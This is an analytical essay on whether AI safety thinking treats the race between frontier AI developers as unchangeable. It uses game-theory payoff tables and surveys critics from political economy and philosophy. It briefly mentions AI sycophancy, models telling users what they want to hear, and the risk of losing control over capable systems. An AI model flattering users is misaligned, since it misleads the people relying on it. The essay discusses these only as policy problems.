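# Whether AI safety thought treats market competition and race dynamics as natural facts

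## The dispute and the economic ideas it rests on

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They compete for customers, staff, investors' money and a technical lead. People who work on AI safety have long worried that a company that takes time to be careful may fall behind one that does not. Critics share this worry, but they argue that much safety strategy treats the competition as fixed and addresses only how to act within it, even though law, finance and public policy created it and could change it.

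A decision at Anthropic shows the reasoning the critics have in mind. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the training and release of its models to safety measures. Under the earlier version, as Semafor summarised it, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

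In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and in September 2026 Karpf saw a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash. He wanted government to change their incentives, and cited a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do far more to hold the industry liable for harm.

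The two positions overlap more than their tone suggests. Karpf agreed outright with a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standard because the others do or may. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) concedes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, and Amodei proposed legislation two months later. Both think competition makes AI more dangerous, and both want government to act. They differ over what someone deciding what to do now should take as given. The critics' charge is naturalization, or treating an arrangement that people made and could change as a fact of nature. The usual reply is descriptive realism, which means reporting competition as it now is and planning for it, without claiming that it must stay that way.

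### Who counts as AI safety thought

"AI safety thought" loosely covers the work of researchers who study how AI systems might fail and how to govern them, writers on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, institutes such as GovAI and AI Impacts, and the safety staff and some of the founders of the frontier developers. These groups overlap, but they have no common doctrine on racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and defended staying near the front to pull rivals towards safer practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that a company doing this also draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that the situation is a race at all in the relevant sense, just as people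 can play chess aggressively against one another without being in a chess tournament. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argued that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish developer.

So a critic who says that "AI safety" accepts the race has to specify which part of AI safety they mean. Opinion is mixed even inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development. Yet Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

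### Why caution can be costly for one firm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. When a developer releases a model that can help someone mount a cyberattack, the developer collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the expected damage. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore invest less in safety than the public would want.

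Firms often compete on safety when buyers bear the harm themselves and can judge it, as makers of child car seats do, so competition is not always the problem. It becomes one when the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller.

Racing adds an externality among the competitors. When one firm spends to raise its own chance of winning, it lowers its rivals' chances, so the firms together spend more on winning, and less on other things, than they would if they decided jointly. The size of this effect depends on competitive pressure, which is how much an actor's chance of winning or surviving falls if it spends less on speed while its rivals do not. Competitive pressure is low for a firm with an unassailable lead and high when two firms are level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both effects with two AI firms, where a rival's progress cuts a firm's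 profits and a disaster ends the profits of both. The firms in the model ignore harm to anybody else, and Fudenberg and Koh remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of that harm into account.

Such effects can add up to a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had all acted differently, as when fishing fleets empty a shared sea. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective-action problem as the company's main justification for its new policy. Whether AI development is a collective-action problem is less settled than the frequent use of the term implies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early AI safety paper on the subject, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) left open whether a development race would produce such a problem and how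 bad it would be.

The last idea is equilibrium. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and it need not be permanent, because a change in the available options or rewards can remove it.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

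Suppose two firms each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers below are their payoffs, with Firm A's listed first. Higher is better, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters for the argument.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B slows, Firm A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Both racing is the only equilibrium. A promise to slow down does not help, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

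Now change one number. The firm that races while the other holds back gets 2 instead of 4.

| Stag hunt | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing. But if B slows, A now prefers to slow as well, since 3 beats 2. The game has two equilibria, both slow or both race, and the firms can get stuck in the worse one simply because they distrust each other. The game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

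Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. In the stag hunt, A expects 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so slowing is better once *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* from slowing and 1 + 3*p* from racing, so racing is always better by one point, even if A is certain that B will slow. Inspections that let each firm see what the other is doing could therefore be enough to solve a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the payoffs must also change.

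Danger can change these payoffs. Suppose that any racing brings a 50% chance of an accident that wipes out everybody's gains. In the first table, the lone racer's expected payoff drops from 4 to 2, and the payoff to each side when both race drops from 1 to 0.5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is even slightly over one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to states that might race to build superintelligence. It argues that the dangers of such a race make it a trust dilemma, so defeat for all is not the only stable outcome.

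Law can also change the payoffs, and by more. If any firm that races in the first table is penalized 2 points, a lone racer again gets 2, but two racers now get −1 each, so slowing becomes the best choice whatever the other firm does.

Companies also watch and respond to one another over years. Askell and colleagues point out that when players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the hope of reciprocity can give a prisoner's dilemma something like the payoffs of a stag hunt. They add that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not vice versa. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. Of the model's two basic patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only mutual restraint is when the risk is high. At risk levels in between, either can be an equilibrium.

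Many descriptions of the AI industry assume the situation in the first table. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), attributes the same view to those who favour racing. It rejects that view, arguing that racing is not in a racer's own interest once the added risks are counted.

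The companies' public statements do not settle which table is right. "We cannot slow down because our rivals will not" is true in both, since a firm facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A wish for everyone to slow together also fits both, because firms in either table do better when all hold back than when all race. The tables differ on whether a firm does better to race or hold back once its rival has slowed. On this point, Lawfare quotes a commitment of sorts from Anthropic, which expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This is a stag-hunt preference, but it is easy to state, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to state it too, since it would profit if a rival believed it and slowed.

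Some people would reject both tables. Anyone who thinks that fast progress is good and fairly safe will rank joint racing above joint restraint, and then there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), taken alone, has this form, since two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Without risk, a pair that always plays unsafe earns 68 each over a whole race, against 59 each for a pair that always plays safe. But unsafe play also adds to the chance of losing everything, and once that chance passes about 13 percent (9 divided by 68), the safe pair earns more on average. Much of the dispute over racing is therefore about how large the risk is, which game theory cannot determine.

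### Where the payoffs come from

The numbers in the tables are assumed, whereas in a market they depend on law and finance. Property law determines who owns a model, its data and the chips that run it. Company law lets investors pool money with limited liability and sets out whose interests directors must serve. Competition law (antitrust in the US) determines what rivals may agree with one another. Investors supply capital on terms that reflect how much growth they expect and how soon. Freese (2026) argues in *Competition Is Not an Excuse* that competition is "not a force of nature", because markets operate inside rules that determine which forms of competition are allowed.

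One of these rules, antitrust law, directly affects safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter frontier developers from testing models jointly and sharing information, even where this would clearly do good. If he is right, the companies' failure to cooperate is partly due to a legal rule that Congress, the courts or the enforcement agencies could clarify.

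### Three questions

The dispute involves three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the next. The first is whether AI safety thought does treat competition as fixed. Single phrases are poor evidence for this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on role-playing games about the future of AI, refers to "natural technology race dynamics", which sounds as if it treats races as a natural fact. But the study also links races between companies to policy, observing that they arise especially when states give companies broad autonomy and ignore the risks.

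People made the rules of this competition, but it does not follow that any particular group can change them soon. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. No single legislature can regulate all the competitors, either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gave the Trump administration's position as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

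Treating competition as fixed may do harm, depending on which game developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not change the players' best choices, since racing is better for each player whatever they believe about the other. In a stag hunt, racing is the best reply only if a player believes the other side will race, so a widely repeated forecast of a race can bring one about. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays by British experts who fear this self-fulfilling effect. A developer can also err in the other direction, by counting on restraint that never comes, and end up with the payoff of 0. The possible harm extends to legislation. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules,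 which could change the terms on which they compete.

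## What critics from political economy argue

Political economy studies how law, ownership and power shape markets, and how markets shape law and power in return. Several critics of AI safety argue in this tradition, and their claims fit together into one argument:

1. AI safety thought treats commercial competition, investor pressure and races between developers as fixed.
2. People made these arrangements through law, finance and public policy, and people could change them.
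3. Treating the arrangements as fixed narrows the remedies that anyone considers, and so helps to keep them in place.
4. A safety strategy that takes them as given is therefore mistaken, or else it serves the companies that gain from them.

Few people reject premise 2 outright. In a conversation that e-flux (2024) published, one speaker recalled Ursula Le Guin's remark about capitalism: "Its power seems inescapable. So did the divine right of kings." But kings kept that right for centuries, so the comparison gives little reason to expect capitalism's power to end soon.

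The conclusion contains two charges that need different evidence. To show that a strategy is mistaken, a critic has to name an overlooked remedy that could work in time. Showing that it is self-serving requires evidence of who gains from it and that this gain helps explain why people favor it.

### Fear of AI as a portrait of the tech company

In 2017 Elon Musk gave the example of an AI that picks strawberries and keeps improving itself until it destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists found this plausible because they already knew start-ups that behave this way, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors while ignoring the damage along the way. Chiang wrote that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with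 "no-holds-barred capitalism."

Chiang observed that the imagined AI can solve problems no human can, yet never considers whether its plan is a good idea. He thought companies had the same defect. Their leaders can step back and question their plans, but the market does not reward them for doing so, which is why the public looks to government for restraint. He found it ironic that technologists wanted to give AI "friendly" goals when nobody had aligned Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good. He suspected that friendly AI was simply more fun to think about than industry regulation. This is an early form of premise 3, since attention to AI takes attention away from regulating companies.

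Chiang considered the more cynical explanation, that large companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had every reason to sound the alarm, was complacent. Chiang concluded that the fears were probably genuine, but that they came from technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue and not from a real threat.

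Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that an analogy cannot show that a danger is unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody takes this as proof that fusion power is impossible. He also thought that accusations of projection, in which people attribute their own faults to something else, were too easy to make about anything. He added that Chiang had the history wrong, because the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took an interest.

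Alexander is right that the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified, but he accepted that companies resemble superintelligent AIs. In his terms, both are non-human optimizers, and Facebook may "know" that people value time with friends offline without having any incentive to act on it. He had also written "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), a well-known essay on destructive competition. So at least one prominent writer on AI risk had seen the problem that Chiang thought technologists could not see. This does not show whether such writers believed anyone could change it.

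### Capitalism as the cause

The journalist Garrison Lovely takes seriously the possibility of human extinction, which Chiang dismissed. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely (2024) complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about it. His economic argument appears under the heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse", a more modest claim than that capitalism is the whole cause.

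The mechanism Lovely described works through finance. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as independent organizations with a mission. By early 2024 Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI in return for 49 percent of its for-profit arm, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the labs' leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, but that investors then put real pressure on them to make a profit. Competition adds to this pressure. Google, alarmed by OpenAI and Microsoft, declared a "code red", changed how much risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff, one of whom had called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, doubted that good intentions mattered much under such competition.

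OpenAI had a legal structure meant to resist this. Its nonprofit board owed its duty to humanity, not to investors, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff, most of them threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Lovely cautioned that this was not simply a contest between safety and profit, since later reporting suggested that the board had acted out of distrust of Altman, not an immediate safety concern. Still, the episode shows that a charter can do little when the staff and the main investor both want something else. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

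Two of the people Lovely interviewed did not treat the market as beyond the reach of law, which complicates premise 1. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, then the leading funder of AI safety organizations, told him that if companies were building things that would kill everyone, the law should restrict them "very stringently". Markus Anderljung of GovAI said that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximize profit.

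Lovely had better evidence for premise 3. In his summary, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he observed that many of the first people to take the extinction risk seriously either did very theoretical research on controlling AI or founded AI companies, partly because of the kind of people the field attracted. He thought a different type of person would have tried to get people to stop building it. The publisher's description of his book *Obsolete* lists the belief that "we" cannot stop the transformation as one of three reasons why people let it proceed. Writing in Jacobin about SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on the largest AI developers, Lovely blamed the governor's veto on a pressure campaign by the tech industry.

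### Races without markets

The main reply to Lovely is that rivals race for power and status as well as money, and would do so under other economic systems. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI.

Some of Lovely's reporting supports the reply. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote on Twitter that digital superintelligence would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, thought much of the appeal was the chance to become "king-emperor of earth". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. If they are right, market forces alone do not explain why companies compete to build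 AGI. Altman credited Yudkowsky, who spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone, with doing more than anybody to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find early funding and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but the two events he cited preceded most of the commercial pressure that Lovely described.

The Soviet reactor programme is a good test of Chalmers's point because it had no shareholders and no market share to win, yet a race between states was enough to push safety aside. Its plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, started its first reactor in 1948, in a hurry to match the American atomic bomb. Managers let workers receive very high doses of radiation to keep up production, and from 1949 the plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers downstream drank from.

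Chernobyl is a less clear example. The RBMK, the type of power reactor that exploded there in April 1986, lacked the full containment building usual in Western plants, and a flaw in its control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted the rods to shut it down. Soviet specialists had observed this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania but had not corrected it. Production targets, thrift and secrecy explain Chernobyl better than racing does, because the Soviet Union was not competing with a rival to build a power station first. The accident shows that an organization can neglect safety without a market or a race if nobody outside it has the standing to inspect its work and object.

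These cases show that people hurry past safety even without markets, though markets may still add to the pressure. The owner of a data centre collects the returns from it, while an official who orders one built usually does not, so private ownership probably draws more money into AI, and faster. Governments also have reasons for caution that companies lack, since they could lose public support after a disaster or mass unemployment. Nobody knows how large the difference would be, because no planned economy has had the chance to build these systems.

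Racing therefore probably has causes beyond capitalism. But the leading American developers in 2026 are companies, and legislators seeking a remedy can change the rules that govern companies without first deciding whether a socialist America would have raced too.

The reply has real force against the expectation that handing AI to the state would end the race. Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, quoted Chiang's later remark that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and added that there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, too. A government that wants to beat a foreign rival would bring that motive to any laboratory it took over.

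### Concentrated corporate power

Critics at the AI Now Institute focus more on a few large companies than on capitalism in general. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) begin around 2012, when it became clear that existing AI methods worked much better with more data and computing power. Large technology companies already controlled both, along with much of the talent and the routes to paying customers, and they moved quickly to strengthen their position. In their account, the industry's preference for ever-larger models benefits its dominant firms, which have helped make it the norm in research too. Even supposed challengers depend on these firms, as OpenAI does on Microsoft.

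The report's first chapter, the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), comes close to making the charge of naturalization explicitly. It argues that talk of AGI makes the future look inevitable, because if one company does not build it, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do little, "as though the race to create AGI has its own momentum." Yet the chapter argues that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead, so the race depends on official help and is hardly a natural fact.

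The chapter argues that people who warn of existential risk (extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) have "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It says their warnings make flawed products look all-powerful and feed the idea that America must keep dangerous AI out of Chinese hands. It also says the warnings reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, which leaves little room for other questions about how AI develops and whom it serves. The chapter adds that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary, and that companies including Anthropic helped set the tests at the American and British safety institutes.

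This is the fullest statement of premise 3, and the evidence for it is mixed. Cotra told Lovely that concern about extinction was, on the merits, "a very anti-industry belief". Lovely also found that of the nearly 700 people who signed the 2023 statement putting extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, only one ran a publicly traded company, and none were Meta executives. But Altman and the heads of other top AI labs, the companies whose race is in question, did sign.

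The charge fits SB 1047 even less well. The bill grew out of concern about the most advanced models and would have been binding. By the AI Now Institute's own account, large parts of the industry fought it hard, Anthropic offered only hedged support, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor opposing it. Here, fear of catastrophic risk widened the range of remedies, and industry opposition helped defeat one of them. The institute's complaint is stronger against voluntary testing than against AI safety as a whole.

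Brennan and colleagues want to break up big companies and make it easier for new ones to enter, which creates a harder problem for this version. If competitive pressure rises when rivals are evenly matched, turning two or three leaders into six could make the race worse. They have an answer, since they also want to change venture-capital funding so that companies can grow slowly, and to ban the most harmful uses of AI outright. But an antimonopoly programme that produced the new competitors before the new rules could leave everyone less safe for a while.

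Some of the report's claims about the AI business now look wrong. It said in June 2025 that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were on the horizon, but by September 2026 Karpf could cite two consecutive profitable quarters at Anthropic. Those profits don't undermine the report's argument about power, and may strengthen it, because a profitable company has more power than one that depends on its backers. They do weaken the suggestion that warnings about powerful AI merely advertise weak products.

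### Technical problems and economic ones

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, first published in Tech Policy Press, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that public debate confuses two kinds of problem. Some are technological, such as an AI mixing up facts or falling for a stupid trick. Others are about incentives, such as who pays for the electricity, who keeps the profits and whether publishers are paid for their work. Their example is an AI assistant for doctors. The same software might give each doctor more time with patients, or it might let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four.

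The distinction helps identify proposals that would not solve the problem they are meant to address. For example, making the assistant more accurate would not save the four doctors' jobs. The distinction also supports premise 2. Schneier and Sanders point out that nothing in the technology requires companies to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale. They cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built using public computers, hydropower and data licensed for the purpose. Apertus shows that a developer need not be a company, but not that a public developer could match the most capable commercial models or would be more careful if it tried.

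However, many of the problems that matter most to AI safety are both technical and economic. Schneier and Sanders class sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they say it persists because companies choose to train models that please users. Similarly, nobody yet knows a reliable way to prevent loss of control over a very capable system, and competition may shorten the time available to find one. Two of the reforms Schneier and Sanders propose, taxing profits and enforcing antitrust law more strictly, would not provide such a method.

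A similar academic view has the same gap. Autor (2026), reviewing a book by the economist Maximilian Kasy, endorsed Kasy's claim that the basic conflicts over AI are "among humans with divergent interests", not between humans and machines. That is true of conflicts over wages, surveillance and ownership, but it holds for every use of AI only if whoever owns a system can also control it, which many safety researchers doubt.

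Schneier and Sanders disagree with AI safety most sharply over speed. They want to steer AI's improvement and spread towards public benefit without slowing either, and they think pauses ignore the underlying social problems. They argue partly that China's success with open models, which anyone can download and run, shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. They therefore regard the American market as open to redesign but treat foreign competition as a reason why restraint must fail. They should either apply Premise 2 to foreign competition as well or explain why it does not apply. A pause is also an economic measure, because if it binds every developer, it removes the advantage that any one of them gains by going faster.

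Critics who agree that the market can change disagree about what should replace it. Schneier and Sanders want AI to serve the public. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put 50 percent of companies' stock into a public fund. It calls for a socialist movement against AI, which it describes as a machine for shifting income and power from labour to capital.

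### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf's criticism of Amodei concerns the last part of the argument, that safety strategy is self-serving. Karpf grants that Amodei means what he says, but objects that each of his proposals for slowing frontier AI development would benefit Anthropic. When Amodei made them, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf said Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

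Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with access much like an employee's and check that it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and enforces this with heavy fines. Without such a requirement, he expected financial incentives to undo the arrangement. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. An evaluator on equal pay would depend on the same funders as the company. He thought the likely result, even if nobody acted in bad faith, would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books it audited until Enron collapsed in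 scandal.

A rule can be good even if Anthropic would gain from it, since a careful company should gain from any rule that punishes carelessness. The better test is whether the company would accept rules that restrict it, such as evaluators it could not dismiss or a regulator with the power to delay its releases. Amodei's defenders can fairly say that voluntary evaluators are available now and a law is not. An evaluator without legal powers may still catch a danger that the company's own staff missed. But if legislators treat the evaluators as a reason not to pass a law, the companies will keep deciding for themselves how fast to develop AI.

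## When describing competition becomes treating it as unchangeable

Karpf and Amodei both describe fierce competition among frontier developers, so the critics cannot be objecting to the description. The charge of naturalization is meaningful only if a strategist can describe the competition and plan around it without treating it as unchangeable.

A strategist naturalizes competition when some group of people could change it, but the strategist believes that nobody could, or gives advice that makes sense only on that belief. A critic therefore has to show both that the strategist relies on the belief and that it is false. The definition follows the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who in a chapter of the anthology *Ideology* (Eagleton 1994) describes an "objectification" mistake, in which people mistake a social phenomenon for a natural one, and especially their own activity for a process outside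 their control. The belief can be unspoken. *How Are Ideologies False* gives the example of seeing poverty as bad luck when it is a foreseeable result of other people's political and economic choices.

"Natural" is a slightly misleading word for something unchangeable. Short sight is natural and glasses correct it, while English spelling was made by people and reformers have failed for centuries to make it regular. So the fact that people made an arrangement is only weak evidence that they could now change it.

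Karl Marx mocked the physiocrats, a school of eighteenth-century French economists, for the illusion that "rents grow out of the soil and not out of society." Good land does bring in rent, but only where the law lets someone own it and charge others for its use. John Mepham, in another chapter of Eagleton's anthology, argues that on Marx's theory such errors don't depend on anyone lying, because everyday experience seems to confirm them. A product manager or strategist who sees a rival release a better model every few months has the same kind of everyday evidence that the race runs by itself, and can sincerely believe that competition is natural.

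### Claims that sound alike

People who call competition "a fact" may mean any of five things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Competition exists | Developers set their pace without regard to one another |
| It will probably continue | A binding law or agreement is close to adoption |
| I cannot change it alone | One actor has the power to end it |
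| It is good | Its harms exceed its benefits |
| No one could change it | Some group, acting together, could change it |

Describing competition becomes naturalization only when a writer falsely claims that no one could change it. A descriptive realist holds that competition exists, that it will probably continue and that they can't end it themselves, but this doesn't imply that nobody could. Praising competition is also different from naturalizing it, since people who think competition is good often think it is fragile. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, pointed out that free-market liberals such as Walter Lippmann called for regulations and penal laws to stop companies and unions from suppressing competition.

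It is easy to slip from predicting that competition will probably continue to assuming that no one could change it. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) define a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if "we could actually bring [it] about". Other philosophers have refined this into the probability of success given that people try. A forecast also depends on how likely people are to try. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments make a serious attempt to change how developers compete, and a 60 percent chance that a serious attempt would succeed. If nothing else would change the competition, the chance of change is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the competition would almost certainly continue would still be wrong to infer that nobody could change it, because a serious attempt would probably succeed.

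Those numbers are invented, and the real chance of success may be tiny. That chance also depends on the deadline. A country might rewrite its competition law in five years but not in five months, so someone who expects decisive AI systems next year can assume the market is fixed until then without treating it as a natural fact. They should still tell readers why they expect those systems so soon.

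### What each cannot do alone

Suppose five developers could bring in a binding rule on testing if any three of them supported it, but none has so far. Each can truthfully say that it cannot change the situation alone, even though any three could change it together.

"Alone" also obscures how much one actor's choice might matter. If each of the other four has an independent 10 percent chance of supporting the rule, there is about a 5 percent chance that exactly two will, leaving the decision to the fifth. If each has a 50 percent chance, that rises to 37.5 percent. A developer that thinks its rivals are wavering therefore has a much stronger reason to speak up, even though it still can't do anything by itself.

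The word "we" needs as much care, because five developers, the US Congress and the world's governments have different powers, and a writer on an AI safety forum may have no influence over any of them. Even a group that has the power may not use it. The three developers, for example, would have to find one another, trust one another and agree on a rule.

Often the obstacle is that others are unwilling. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* calls such constraints "Rubber Walls" and distinguishes them from "Boundaries", arguing that the nature of a constraint affects how people should respond to it. In a race, each developer chooses not to slow down, and that choice constrains the others. A chief executive who says that competition makes slowing impossible is partly describing the choices of several companies, including their own.

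### What holds a market up

Polanyi argued from the history of nineteenth-century Britain that market competition needed the state's help, whereas people who think of competition as natural tend to assume that it would carry on unaided. Cotton was the leading free-trade industry, yet it had grown up with protective tariffs, export bounties and indirect wage subsidies. A competitive labour market required the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which used the threat of hunger to make people work, and it required officials to administer the Act. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," Polanyi wrote. He meant that states built free markets deliberately, while legislators introduced later limits on them, such as factory inspection and public health law, in response to one practical problem at a time.

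Polanyi later described every economy as "instituted". Mosar (2021), in *The Always Instituted Economy and the Disembedded Market*, explains that Polanyi distinguished the pattern in which goods move from the institutions that support it. In the Trobriand Islands, for example, kinship rules kept goods moving by requiring a man to assist his sister's family, while his wife's brother assisted his. Buying and selling similarly depend on a system of linked markets in which prices can form. For Mosar, the idea is meant to show that every economic system could have been otherwise. Applied to AI, it directs attention to the funding terms, contracts and laws that give developers more reason to hurry.

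Historians have objected that markets mattered more before the nineteenth century than Polanyi allowed. His evidence that markets need upkeep still holds, but it also suggests that reform can be slow. By his dates, it took twenty years for four countries to accept the cost of laws on compensation for injured workers. Germany passed its law in 1879, England in 1880, Austria in 1887 and France in 1899.

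Polanyi also saw something as inevitable, since he thought modern industrial conditions forced legislators to restrain markets. The Brazilian philosopher and politician Roberto Unger distrusted claims of inevitability from any side. *False Necessity* (Unger 2004, first published in 1987) presents an alternative to Marxism that explains why social arrangements exist without denying that they could have been different. By that standard, critics of capitalism can also treat competition as a natural fact. Someone who says that developers will race until capitalism ends has no more reason to examine smaller remedies than someone who thinks they will race forever.

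In *Politics*, Unger treats openness to change as a matter of degree, comparing institutions by how far people can challenge them "in the midst of ordinary social life". The parts of AI competition differ in the same way. Rivalry between great powers offers no scheduled opportunity for change like the renewal of a funding contract.

### Planning around one's own failings

Sometimes a group could restrain itself but foresees that it will not. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people should treat this kind of foreseen failure as fixed when they choose what to do now. Holly Smith published the first version of the standard case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in an influential 1986 paper.

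The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version of the Professor Procrastinate case in which a student asks her to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

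Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because what would happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Both views have problems. If she follows the possibilists' advice, the student will end up with nothing, but actualists seem to excuse her from a duty because of her own bad habit.

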